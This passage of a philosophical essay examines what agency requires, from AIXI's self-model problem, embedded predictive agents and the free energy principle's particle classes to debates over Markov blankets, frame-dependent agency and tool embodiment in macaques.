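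AIXI's defenders reply that it could learn to avoid damage as other learners do. Engineers could connect sensors that lower its reward whenever something strikes its body, just as pain teaches a child to avoid a stove before she knows physiology. AIXI could also watch its own body through a camera and learn what happens when a motor burns out. Many people who believed their minds were immaterial souls still avoided physical danger.

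Critics answer that an agent can learn from pain only if it survives the injury, and it would not survive the anvil. A learner that has felt only small penalties near the edge of a cliff may suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom. It may also conclude that the penalties come from the engineer standing nearby with a remote control, and will stop once he leaves. AIXI could then judge jumping to be a worthwhile experiment, because it assumes that it will be able to use the result. The comparison with people doesn't entirely help the defenders. Children born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they are not Cartesian planners.

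In a better version of the defence, engineers interfere with AIXI's processor in small, reversible ways before giving it a powerful body, so that when it tries to raise an arm, the arm goes down. AIXI can represent a world in which its commands sometimes fail to get through. If interference with one particular box always had this effect, AIXI could infer that crushing the box would cut off its commands permanently.

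But when interference changes the action itself, standard AIXI treats the altered action as one it chose, and so misses the evidence of interference. One proposed variant works out at each step what it *would* have chosen in the past, and can then compare this with what it sees its body do. Such an agent would probably avoid the anvil, but it would still not represent the box as what does its thinking.

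### Where a self-model changes the decision

This matters in the following example, where a planner runs a delivery van for ten days. Each day it can send the van over the hill, which earns 10 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, or through the valley, which always earns 7. The hill earns 8 points a day on average.

Two versions of the planner, one with a model of itself and one without, have the same accurate model of the roads, so both choose the hill every day and expect 80 points. The self-model makes no difference because neither route affects the planner.

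Now add two options on the first morning, each of which uses up the whole day:

- A buyer offers 30 points for a circuit board in the van. The planner runs on this board, and without it the van will stand still.
- For 5 points, the planner can replace its route-finding program with a better one, which would find routes worth 10 points a day.

The version without a self-model knows that the board will leave the van and that the program will change. But, like AIXI, it assumes that its later choices will come from its current calculation.

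| Choice on the first morning | Expected without a self-model | Expected with a self-model | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver as usual | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Sell the board | 30 + 9 × 8 = 102 | 30 | 30 |
| Replace the program | −5 + 9 × 8 = 67 | −5 + 9 × 10 = 85 | 85 |

The planner without a self-model sells the board and ends up with 30 points, while the one with a self-model replaces the program and earns 85 on average. Both planners make the same assumptions about the roads, the prices and the physics of circuit boards, but different ones about how the planner's later choices depend on what happens today.

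The self-model need not contain much. Suppose the planner without one had learned that the van moves only while the board is in place. It would then expect 30 points from selling the board and would refuse the offer, without having to think "that board is me". Its representation of the board would now count as a self-model under the earlier conditions, because it tracks a part of the planner, guides the planner's actions and can be wrong. The position marker in the robot Robbie's map met the same conditions without any first-person thought.

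A planner can represent damage as a fault in the connection between its choices and the van, but it can't represent a better program this way if it assumes that it already makes the best choices. To see why the new program is worth 5 points, the planner has to represent its present way of choosing as worse than the new program's. So a planner may avoid destroying itself by learning about objects in the world, but planning its own improvement seems to require a model of how it decides.

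### Putting the planner into its own model

An agent is embedded if it is part of the world it acts on and reasons about. Every real agent is embedded, but it is difficult to give an ideal planner a theory of the world that includes the planner itself.

One simple idea is to make AIXI predict its own actions along with its percepts, as if a single process generated both. Wyeth and Hutter study this variant, which they call joint AIXI. They expected problems and found one in an extremely simple world, where each percept repeats the last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor fails to learn this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole correct sequence of percepts falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor, which predicts only percepts, does learn the rule.

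Roughly, the trouble arises because joint AIXI also uses the actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true. An opponent who picks the actions can therefore keep shifting weight to hypotheses that predict the percepts badly. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if one rescales the probabilities so that they always add up to one, the system eventually learns to predict any deterministic world of the kind AIXI considers. Whether anything similar holds for worlds with chance in them is an open problem.

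The theorems show that having an ideal learner predict the agent's actions as well can make it worse at something simple. But none of this proves that an embedded AIXI would drop the anvil. The theorems concern prediction when an adversary picks the actions, whereas joint AIXI would pick its own, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever produce a sequence like the adversary's.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version called reflective AIXI. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. The oracle lets the agent include agents like itself among its hypotheses. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself, the option that best showed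 how the two delivery planners differed.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for several agents that learn about one another. Each agent has hypotheses about whole "universes" that include its own way of choosing, and it predicts its own actions as well as what it will perceive.

Meulemans and colleagues motivate self-prediction with a regress. To predict another agent, I need to know what that agent expects of me, which depends on what it thinks I expect of it, and so on. An agent that leaves itself out of its model can't make this prediction correctly. The researchers report a proof that agents which predict themselves can predict one another consistently if the true universe is among the hypotheses each of them considers. Such agents end up close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly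 the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with that of the others. The researchers then use reflective oracles to construct ideal agents whose hypotheses include the true universe.

The practical difference appears when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Let p be the probability that the copy makes the same choice, whatever that choice is:

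expected points from cooperating = 3p

expected points from defecting = p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better whenever p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A self-predicting agent that recognizes its copy will put p close to 1 and cooperate. An agent that treats its own choice as independent of the copy's will defect, because defecting scores more whatever the copy does. Two such agents get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

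Some decision theorists would say that the cooperating agent has made a mistake, because it should count only what its choice causes, and its choice doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, on which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news. The example still shows that a self-model can change what an agent does even when no option would damage or improve the agent, because its own choice is evidence about the other player.

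### Termites and captains

All these planners calculate in one place. Daniel Dennett often used termites to show how much a system can do without such a centre. A termite colony builds a mound with chambers and air shafts, repairs it, and defends it. No termite has a plan of the mound or knows that there is a colony, though the work looks planned. Each termite responds to what it meets, such as a draught or the smell of freshly laid mud, and the mound results from thousands of these responses.

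Dennett thinks a human brain is more like the colony than we suppose, with many processes running side by side and no inner boss supervising them. He calls the self a "center of narrative gravity". An object's centre of gravity helps us predict how it will tip over, though it isn't any particular atom in the object. In Dennett's view, talk of a self likewise helps to organize and predict what a person does, without naming any part of the brain.

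In *Saving the Baby* (2006), the philosopher Jenann Ismael agrees that there is no inner boss, but thinks that a person, unlike a termite mound, also steers by a model of herself and her surroundings. The model works like the chart on a ship. Lookouts report the bearings of lighthouses, and a navigator combines the reports to mark the ship's position on the chart. The crew can then use it to set a course for the whole ship without any single sailor having to know everything.

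Ismael distinguishes systems that organize themselves from systems that govern themselves. In a self-organizing system, the parts follow their own rules and a useful pattern emerges. A self-governing system gathers information about its overall situation, forms goals for the whole and directs its parts accordingly. She thinks it needs a central self-representation to do this.

A system can make a decision as a whole without a model of itself. When a honeybee swarm needs a new home, for example, scouts inspect possible sites and advertise them with dances that last longer for better sites. More scouts then visit the good sites, until enough gather at one and the swarm moves there. The swarm compares several sites and usually chooses well, although no bee compares them all or has a model of the swarm.

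Ismael could reply that the swarm can't evaluate whether its way of choosing suits the present situation. If a certain kind of site became dangerous, a navigator who learned of it could change the plan at once, while the bees might have to wait for evolution. The delivery planners differ in a similar way, since the better program is useful only to something that can evaluate its own way of deciding. This difference supports the claim that self-government needs self-representation, but it gives less reason to think that the representation must be in one place. It also doesn't show that every agent needs to govern itself in Ismael's sense, because the termites still behave purposefully without doing so.

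### Does a hostile world require a self?

Termites usually face the problems their rules evolved to solve. The robust-agency argument, which holds that agency in a changing or hostile environment requires the active maintenance of a self, concerns what happens when the problems change because somebody wants the agent to fail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In a contest, an opponent tries to predict what you will do, so any fixed way of acting stops working once the opponent has learned it.
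2. You therefore have to keep thinking, but thinking takes time and energy, and you can't think about everything.
3. To decide what is worth thinking about, something has to bear the costs of thinking and collect the benefits.
4. A system that fails to maintain itself as such a unit will lose to systems that do, and will eventually disappear.

Its supporters find the same pattern at several scales. Cells in a body live among close relatives, which makes their surroundings more predictable, and the immune system kills cells that stop cooperating. A firm can spare its members from negotiating a new contract for every task, and it fires people who work against it.

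The "self" in this argument is the self-maintaining kind that even a bacterium has. The argument is most persuasive as a claim about which systems last. A system that nothing else protects or repairs must protect and repair itself or perish. But a system can act well in a contest without maintaining itself. A chess program beats strong opponents who are trying to mislead it, while other people pay for its electricity and replace its broken parts. Supporters may answer that such a program handles only one game, and that the claim concerns agents that have to cope with many situations. That narrows the claim considerably, and someone else could maintain even a more versatile machine.

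The argument also doesn't show that an agent in a contest needs a self-*model*. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. This player needs a source of random numbers but no information about itself.

A self-model becomes useful to a player who wants to win more than half of the decided rounds. Suppose a player has chosen rock 60% of the time and each of the other moves 20% of the time. An opponent who notices will switch to paper, winning 60% of rounds and losing 20% if the player's habits don't change, for an average gain of 0.4 points per round. If the player tracks its own moves, it can foresee the switch and play scissors. It has to represent its own habits because the opponent is using them to choose its moves.

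## Systems that do and do not infer their own actions

A rock-paper-scissors player who tracks her own moves has beliefs about what she does, while a player who picks at random doesn't need them. One way to draw this distinction for physical systems in general is to use the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others applied first to the brain and later to anything that persists. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) uses it to classify systems by which of their parts influence which others, and by what the systems can be described as inferring.

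### States and blankets

The framework sorts the variables that describe a thing and its surroundings into four groups. Internal states belong to the thing's interior and external states to its surroundings, and neither influences the other directly. Sensory states carry influence inwards, so external states affect them directly but internal states don't. Active states carry influence outwards, so internal states affect them directly but external states don't. In a single-celled organism, for example, the membrane's surface might be sensory, and the protein filaments beneath it, which can change the cell's shape, might be active.

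The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, which means that they make the inside statistically independent of the outside:

p(external, internal | sensory, active) = p(external | sensory, active) × p(internal | sensory, active)

For example, suppose food is present half the time. A cell's receptor is on with probability 0.9 if there is food and 0.1 if there isn't. A signal inside the cell is on with probability 0.8 if the receptor is on and 0.2 if it is off. The example leaves out active states, so the receptor alone is the blanket.

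| What an observer knows | Probability of food |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| The signal is on | 0.74 |
| The receptor is on | 0.90 |
| The receptor and the signal are both on | 0.90 |
| The receptor is on and the signal is off | 0.90 |

The signal is evidence of food only because it is evidence about the receptor. An observer who already knows the receptor's state learns nothing more about food from the signal.

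Friston and colleagues call a thing of any size with such a blanket a particle, so a cell or a person can be one, but the universe as a whole can't because it has no external states. They add a condition that allows an observer to attribute beliefs to a particle. When the receptor in the example is on, the signal is usually on too, and food is 90% likely. When the receptor is off, the signal is usually off and food is 10% likely. An observer can therefore treat the signal's two states as two beliefs about food. A "belief" here is only a probability distribution that can be matched with internal states, much like the beliefs attributed to a heater in the theorem about embodied regulators. The matching fails if the signal is usually on whatever the receptor does, because then one internal state would have to stand for two different beliefs.

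Free energy measures how well such a particle is doing, in a special sense:

free energy = improbability of the particle's own states + error in its belief

Both terms are in units of log probability, and the second is zero when the belief matches the correct probabilities. Friston and colleagues show that, when the matching condition holds, the most likely internal history is also the one with the lowest free energy. Saying that a particle minimizes free energy means only this, and doesn't require the particle to calculate anything.

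### Inert, active, conservative and strange particles

The classification starts with the simplest pattern of influence and changes one feature at a time. The bacterium in the table is an added example.

| Kind of particle | Influences | What one can describe it as inferring | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | External states affect sensory states, which affect internal states. There are no active states | The external states | A Bayesian filter, which estimates a hidden quantity from noisy readings |
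| Active | Internal states also affect active states, which affect external states | The external states | A bacterium that swims while water molecules knock it about |
| Conservative | As in an active particle, but random disturbances of the particle's own states are negligible | The external states | A thermostat |
| Strange | As in a conservative particle, but active states do not directly affect internal states | The external states and its own actions | A simulated arm that writes by hand |

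The internal states of an inert particle never affect anything outside it, so an outside observer could not find out whether those states track the world. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. They restrict any claims about minds to active particles, which they say keeps the framework from implying that everything has a mind.

Conservative particles are typically large things, in which random disturbances average out. What such a particle does depends only on the history of its sensory states, and its actions look like attempts to make its predictions come true. A thermostat that "predicts" 20 degrees and registers 18 turns on the heating, which removes the difference. Over longer stretches of time, the behaviour of a conservative particle looks like a compromise between two aims:

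expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain

The cost of a sensation is how unusual it is for a particle of this kind, so a fish out of water has sensations with a very high cost. Friston and colleagues prove that the most likely behaviour minimizes the difference, so a conservative particle appears to seek its usual conditions and to try to learn about its surroundings.

In the handwriting simulation, six internal variables rise and fall in turn, and each represents a place that attracts the writer's finger. The system uses these variables to predict how its arm should feel and look. Its active states then apply forces to the joints until the sensations match the predictions. The finger traces shapes like the letters "j" and "a" without any part of the system issuing a command to move. One of the internal variables responds to downward strokes when the system writes.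 It also responds, with a slight delay, when the system only sees the same movement, as if another agent were writing.

### Why hidden actions become something to infer

When a system's actions no longer directly influence its internal states, the system has to infer those actions, rather than having fewer beliefs about them.

Imagine a fish that feels water flowing past its sides. The flow could come from a stroke of its own tail, which happens half the time, or from a current, which is present 20% of the time. Assume the two causes are independent and either is enough to produce the flow.

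Friston and colleagues call a particle ordinary if its active states directly affect its internal states. If the fish is ordinary, the stroke is one of the facts from which it infers the current. Given the flow and a stroke, the probability of a current is still 0.2. Given the flow without a stroke, it is 1. If the fish is strange, it has only the flow to go on. The probability of a flow is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the probability of a stroke rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and that of a current to 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The fish's own movement is now one of the possible causes of what it feels, and its belief has to cover both:

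ordinary particle: belief = p(external | sensory, active)

strange particle: belief = p(external, active | sensory)

An agent can believe that a stroke occurred without believing that it made the stroke. Friston and colleagues also illustrate this with a fish. An observer sees the fish searching for food, while the fish believes that it is moving through the water in a lucky way that keeps bringing food to its mouth. Its active states make this belief come true. Similarly, someone holding a game controller might believe that she is watching a recording. If her thumb moves whenever she expects the character to turn, the character will turn, and she will conclude that she remembers the recording well.

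The fish doesn't know that it is the agent because it has beliefs about the outside world and its own movements, but none that connect those movements to the internal states that produce them. Earlier in the paper, Friston and colleagues say that a strange particle has "a sense of selfhood". This seems to conflict with their description of the fish, which is more modest and which the mathematics supports. They add that the fish could learn which of its internal signals precede which sensations, and so become aware that it can control what happens. They suggest that a system needs beliefs about its own beliefs to recognize itself as the author of its actions.

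### Particles with beliefs about their own beliefs

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa develop that suggestion in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024). They divide a particle's internal states into a lower level, which has beliefs about the world, and a higher level, which has beliefs about the lower one. They call a particle with both levels metacognitive, after the psychological term for thinking about one's own thinking.

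In a passive metacognitive particle, the higher level has to infer part of the lower level from the sensory states they share. For instance, a person who suddenly can't taste her coffee may be surprised and begin to examine what she is experiencing. An active metacognitive particle is a particle within a particle. A second blanket surrounds its higher level, with sensory states that register the lower-level beliefs and active states that can change them. These active states can, for example, change how much confidence a lower-level belief carries, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa treat as a model of attention. They call such changes mental actions.

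The higher level can also have a belief about how the lower-level internal states vary with the particle's movements. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose that this belief is the sense of agency, the experience of causing one's own actions. They measure its strength by mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a system believes that it is in a "press" state half the time and that its finger's movement matches its state 90% of the time. The mutual information is then about 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. If the system believes that its finger moves independently of its internal states, the mutual information is 0 and the system has no sense of agency, even if those states do control the finger.

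The proposal explains how a system can act without feeling that it acts, but its measure, mutual information, leaves out part of what people mean by authorship. A passenger who knows the route may anticipate every turn the driver makes. She correctly believes that her expectations and the car's movements go together, yet she doesn't feel that she is driving. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a belief that one's internal states cause a movement from a belief that they merely accompany it. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa describe a belief about causal dependence, but their formula measures only association.

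For now, the proposal is mainly a precise hypothesis. It predicts that the measure will match people's behaviour in an experiment where participants move several squares on a screen and try to work out which one they control. The exact conditions under which metacognitive particles exist, and simulations of them, are left to future work.

One can add further levels, each with beliefs about the one below. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that the number of levels must be finite, because each one adds complexity, which is justified only if it improves predictions. The innermost states would then have beliefs about other states, but nothing in the system would have beliefs about them, so a system's model of itself would always be incomplete. They also speculate that particles without metacognition might have experiences without a sense of agency or of being separate from the world. This assumes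 that beliefs in the technical sense are related to experience, which they acknowledge is under debate.

### Acting without beliefs about action

If having active states is enough for acting, some systems in the classification act without any beliefs about their actions. An ordinary active particle influences its surroundings through its internal states and has beliefs only about those surroundings. A strange particle has beliefs about its movements but doesn't attribute those movements to itself. Acting, believing that a movement is happening, and believing that one is its source are therefore three different things, and the equations for acting don't require either belief.

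However, an ordinary particle lacks beliefs about its actions only in a technical sense. The scheme treats those actions as given rather than inferred, so it doesn't count information about them as belief. The particle's actions still affect its internal states directly, so those states may carry a great deal of information about what it is doing. Some might pass the earlier test for a self-model, if they guide behaviour and can be wrong.

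The definition of a strange particle can also be easy to meet. In *E. coli*, the motors send no signal back to the steering pathway. If the motors count as active states and the pathway as internal states, the absence of this influence is what makes a particle strange. Friston and colleagues mention chemotaxis as an example of short-sighted behaviour in a conservative particle. If their other conditions also hold, the bacterium has beliefs about its own swimming, although nothing in its pathway looks like a record of it. The beliefs that the scheme attributes to organisms are therefore a poor guide to which of them have self-models.

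### Boundaries in the model and in the world

The classification also depends on the blanket being a real feature of the system. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a tool for simplifying calculations with networks of variables. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, argues that writers on the free energy principle have gradually come to treat this tool as a physical boundary around an organism. The paper therefore distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to exist independently of any model.

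Under Pearl's definition, every variable in a network has a blanket, made up of the variables that directly influence it, the variables it directly influences, and any other variables that directly influence the latter. One has to choose the internal variable first, so one can't use the blanket to decide which variables are internal. In a 2013 simulation, Friston let particles move through a "primordial soup" until they settled, then picked the eight most densely connected ones as internal. The particles in their blanket formed a ring that looks like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the analysis included only the electrochemical forces between particles and ignored the mechanical ones without a reason.

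Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to show how a blanket can differ from an agent's boundary. A doctor's hammer can make a patient's spinal neurons fire, and so can a command from the patient's brain. If the brain's command counts as the internal state, the spinal neurons are active states, because the command influences them. But the hammer influences them too, so by Pearl's definition it also belongs to the patient's blanket. If the spinal neurons count as internal instead, the movement of the leg becomes the active state, and anyone who kicks the leg is part of the blanket. They conclude that telling the agent from its surroundings requires further assumptions, and that the philosophical conclusions depend on these assumptions.

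Friston and colleagues avoid the hammer problem by ruling out direct influences from external to active states. This rule determines which variables can form a blanket, but someone still has to choose which variables describe the system and how finely to divide them. A direct link in a coarse model may be a chain of several steps in a finer one.

Technical objections have also changed the theory. Bruineberg and colleagues report that in 2020 Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai questioned some of the assumptions behind Friston's use of Markov blankets, and that later versions define the blanket by the absence of certain influences. This doesn't guarantee independence at a single moment. Suppose a light sensor registered that yesterday was bright, and a memory inside the system still records it. The memory is evidence about today's weather even to an observer who knows today's sensor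 reading, because yesterday's weather helps predict today's. But an observer who knows the sensor's whole history learns nothing more about today's weather from the memory. This may be one advantage of the 2022 version, which applies the independence condition to histories rather than to momentary states.

Friston and colleagues say it only "looks as if" the internal states infer anything, because an observer outside the blanket has access only to sensory and active states. They also cite a theorem that any behaviour is optimal for some combination of preferences and prior beliefs, so an observer can't tell from optimal behaviour which beliefs a system really has, if any. They grant that neuroscientists can observe the internal states by examining the brain directly.

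The qualification protects the theory from some objections, but it also applies to the claim that the fish doesn't know it is acting. The equations can't show that a real fish lacks the belief that it is swimming, but they do show that we can describe a system as acting on its surroundings without attributing this belief to it. That is useful for working out what agency requires, even if no real fish lacks the belief.

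### Is a blanket too cheap?

The possibility matters only if these systems are agents. Enactivists, who hold that minds and agency grow out of the self-maintaining activity of living things, often doubt that having a blanket is enough to make something an agent. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) discuss the worry that a pebble has one too. Friston had earlier answered that a plant exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, while a stone is largely in equilibrium with them, but van Es and Kirchhoff point out that stones also absorb and release heat. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa later distinguished systems that merely have a blanket from those whose internal states encode beliefs. That distinction might exclude some stones, but it wouldn't exclude a thermostat.

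The division into four kinds of state has a related problem. Swapping the labels "internal" and "external", and "sensory" and "active", leaves the permitted influences exactly the same. Judging by the blanket alone, the pond could be the agent and the fish its environment. Friston and colleagues say that conservative particles break this symmetry because they are free of random disturbances while their surroundings are not. But a boulder in a turbulent river is also steadier than the water around it, and this doesn't make it an agent.

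Van Es and Kirchhoff keep the framework but propose adding autonomy, which is essentially the self-maintaining network that Barandiaran and colleagues use to define a minimal agent. Requiring autonomy would exclude the pebble, but the blanket would then no longer be what makes something an agent.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, concede that one can model even swinging pendulums as inferring each other's states. They call this "mere" active inference and contrast it with "adaptive" active inference, in which a system changes its relation to its surroundings by selecting actions for their expected effect on future free energy. Their example is a simulated bacterium that learned to climb a chemical gradient. The two kinds of system are modelled differently, but they are harder to tell apart by their behaviour, because Friston and colleagues prove that *every*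 conservative particle looks as if it minimizes expected free energy. The distinction must therefore depend on what happens inside the system, which the "as if" description does not specify.

Kiverstein and colleagues also answer two objections. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that organisms change irreversibly, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or a person learns a skill, whereas a system that returns to a steady state keeps no trace of its history. Aguilera and colleagues argue that the framework's mathematics applies only to systems that interact symmetrically with their environment, so it can't capture the asymmetry that minimal agency requires. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that it is too early to give up on the framework. Some systems repeatedly approach stable patterns without settling into any of them, and the framework might describe how such systems retain their history.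 They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the models that would show this.

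## Where an agent ends

Anyone who uses Markov blankets has to choose the variables that describe a system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every claim that something is an agent depends on choices of this kind, which together they call a reference frame. A passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and on their view a thermostat or a person is likewise an agent only relative to a frame. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a genuine agent draws its own boundary, which means that an observer can be wrong about where that boundary is.

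### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues start from the three conditions for minimal agency but split the one about norms into having a goal and adapting behaviour to it. They then make a claim about each of the four properties:

- Individuality: nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and important facts about it change with the boundary we choose.
- Source of action: whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model of it.
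- Goals: every system that produces outputs behaves as if it had some goal, so we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- Adaptivity: whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour we count.

A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if it aimed at 20 degrees, and a rock behaves as if it aimed to convince everyone that it is a rock. A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change.

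One example of an unclear boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who imagined a person holding a stick. If she grips it firmly to find her way across a dark room, she seems to feel the floor at its tip, and we naturally group the stick with her hand. If she holds it loosely and examines it, the stick is another object in the room.

In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) showed how much can depend on where we draw the line between a learning program and its environment. Suppose a program learns to play a video game from the picture on the screen, and engineers shrink the picture before the program processes it. The program runs identically whether we count the shrinking as part of the program, which then receives a sharp picture and discards some detail, or as part of the game, which then supplies a coarse picture.

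In Jiang's simplest example, two situations, A and B, occur equally often, and only one action is available. It earns 1 point in A and nothing in B, but the learner can't tell them apart and expects 0.5 in both. With unlimited data, a standard theorem guarantees the learner at least this much:

guaranteed reward = best possible average − 2 × √(mean squared error of the learner's estimate)

| | The failure to tell A from B belongs to the agent | It belongs to the environment |
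|---|---|---|
| Situations the environment presents | A and B | One |
| True value of the action | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Error of the estimate | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed average reward | 0.5 − 2 × √0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The guarantee in the middle column is worthless, since no outcome earns less than 0. Yet both columns describe the same learner.

The best policy can also change with the boundary. At one extreme, we treat every chance event as settled in advance and assume an ideal player who knows how each coin will land. Jiang proves that such a player can be a useless teacher. Suppose a game ends with a guess about a hidden coin, and careful play beforehand makes heads more likely. A student who can't see the coin should play carefully and guess heads. A teacher who can see it always guesses correctly, so she has no reason to play carefully, and the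 student can't learn careful play from her demonstrations.

However, the average reward that a given policy earns from the usual starting point doesn't depend on the boundary, and neither does the behaviour of many learning algorithms. Jiang's results therefore support the claim that important quantities depend on the boundary, but those quantities measure how well a learner is doing and don't determine whether it is an agent. The teacher example also gives us a reason not to treat all boundaries as equally good, because if we draw the boundary without considering what the student can see, we give her a standard she can't use.

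Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that choosing a boundary only settles which system we are talking about. They answer that their argument also rests on the other three properties. But their claim about goals concerns what behaviour alone can reveal. Barandiaran and colleagues think a system's internal organization is much better evidence, and on that evidence a rock, unlike a cell, loses nothing by failing at its supposed goal.

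The claim about the source of action is harder to reject. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, simulated creatures whose boundaries they had fixed in advance, with at most two sensors, two motors and four internal units. Over 30,000 generations, the creatures evolved to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The researchers calculated how far the internal units, rather than the sensors, had caused each movement. The internal share was higher in creatures that had evolved with only one sensor, which had to combine information from several moments to do the same task. The measurement gives a definite result once the boundary is set, but if we counted the units that store past information as part of the surroundings, the same movement would have a largely external cause.

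### The observer regress

Barandiaran and colleagues reject observer-dependent boundaries because they lead to the regress described earlier, in which each observer needs another. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this argument and accepts that a system that determined its own boundary would avoid the regress. But the paper is about how a system initiates its actions rather than how it could determine a boundary.

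The regress shows only that not every individual can get its unity from another individual. Two people couldn't each draw the other's boundary, since neither could go first. A better reply for Abel and colleagues is that a frame doesn't need an observer. A train moves relative to the ground when nobody is watching, because its motion is a relation between the train and the ground. In the same way, a system could be an agent relative to a certain boundary even if nobody had ever considered that boundary. So the regress is a good argument against the view that observers make things into agents, but not against the view that agency depends on a frame.

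Researchers still disagree about whether the way a system works makes some boundaries better than others. Barandiaran and colleagues propose looking at which processes depend on which. In a simple plant cell, the membrane holds the enzymes together and the enzymes help to make the membrane, so both belong to the cell. The enzymes also depend on sunlight, but the sun does not depend on them, so it belongs to the environment. A boundary that included the sun and the membrane but left out the enzymes would not match this pattern of dependence.

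The test doesn't always give a single answer. A termite colony repairs the air shafts in its mound and would suffocate if air stopped circulating through them. Since the colony and the circulation depend on each other, the circulation seems to be part of the system, even though it happens outside the termites' bodies. The same question arises for the bacteria in a person's gut. The answer also varies with the time span. Over a minute, a person depends on her lungs and hardly at all on farmers, but over a year she depends on both, and the farmers may depend a little on her buying their food.

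Barandiaran and colleagues accept part of this. They expect most natural agents to combine several self-maintaining organizations, such as a metabolism, an immune system, patterns of neural activity and social habits, and they allow these organizations to share the same material. They therefore need to claim only that some boundaries match how processes depend on one another and others don't, not that each piece of matter belongs to exactly one agent.

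There can be facts about where an agent ends even if there are several good ways to draw its boundary. London's population depends on whether we mean the small historic City or Greater London, but once we specify which, there is a correct count. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but the existence of alternatives isn't enough to show that. They leave open which principles should guide the choice, and suggest that one might prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what a system does. If that principle nearly always favours a whole bacterium over its left half plus some water, the choice isn't arbitrary in any worrying sense. Abel and colleagues present their case for frame-dependence as philosophical and say they have yet to define a frame precisely or prove the claim.

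### What an agent controls, maintains and represents

It is hard to say where an agent ends, partly because the question combines three others: what the agent controls directly, what it keeps in existence by its own activity, and what it represents as itself. In ordinary cases, such as a healthy hand, the answers agree, so we seldom need to separate the questions.

| | Controls it directly | Maintains it | Represents it as part of itself |
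|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hand that an injection has paralysed | No | Yes | Usually |
| A liver | Not at will | Yes | Barely |
| A rake in skilled use | Yes | No | Perhaps, for a while |
| A rubber hand in the illusion described below | No | No | Yes, for a while |

Bohr's stick is less puzzling once we separate the questions of control, representation, and maintenance. A person who grips the stick controls it and may represent it as an extension of her arm, but her body doesn't supply it with blood or repair its cracks. Each of these questions has a fairly clear answer, even though "Is the stick part of her?" has no single answer.

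What an agent controls also changes as it learns. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between a learning agent's actions and its observations can shift as its control and understanding grow. For instance, a baby at first only observes the sound of a rattle. Once she discovers that shaking her arm produces it, making the sound becomes an action she can take. This doesn't make the rattle part of her, any more than moving your eyes makes the visible scene part of you.

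### Rakes and rubber hands

The best-known evidence that a tool can alter what an animal represents comes from Atsushi Iriki and his colleagues, who trained Japanese macaques to pull in food with a rake. These monkeys don't normally use tools in the wild, but according to *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, they can learn to retrieve out-of-reach food with two weeks of intensive training. The researchers recorded from neurons in the parietal lobe, near the top of the brain, that respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. Such a neuron's visual receptive field is the area of space in which a visible object makes it respond.

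After the monkeys had used the rake, these fields expanded to include the length of the rake or the space it could reach. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* adds that the expansion faded when the monkeys went back to retrieving food by hand. Iriki's group also found that the fields expanded only when the monkey used the rake, not when it just held it. The researchers concluded that the monkey's brain had incorporated the rake into its representation of the body.

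The recordings can be read more cautiously. *From embodying tool to embodying alien limb* describes the main finding as a change in which parts of space the brain treats as near, and as only indirect evidence that the brain can include objects in its representation of the body. A neuron that responds to a raisin at the far end of a rake could be registering that the raisin is close to part of the body, or that the monkey can now reach it. Registering that the raisin is within reach wouldn't require the monkey to represent the rake as part of itself. In either case, the neuron's response depends on what the monkey can do, which may be why the change fades so quickly.

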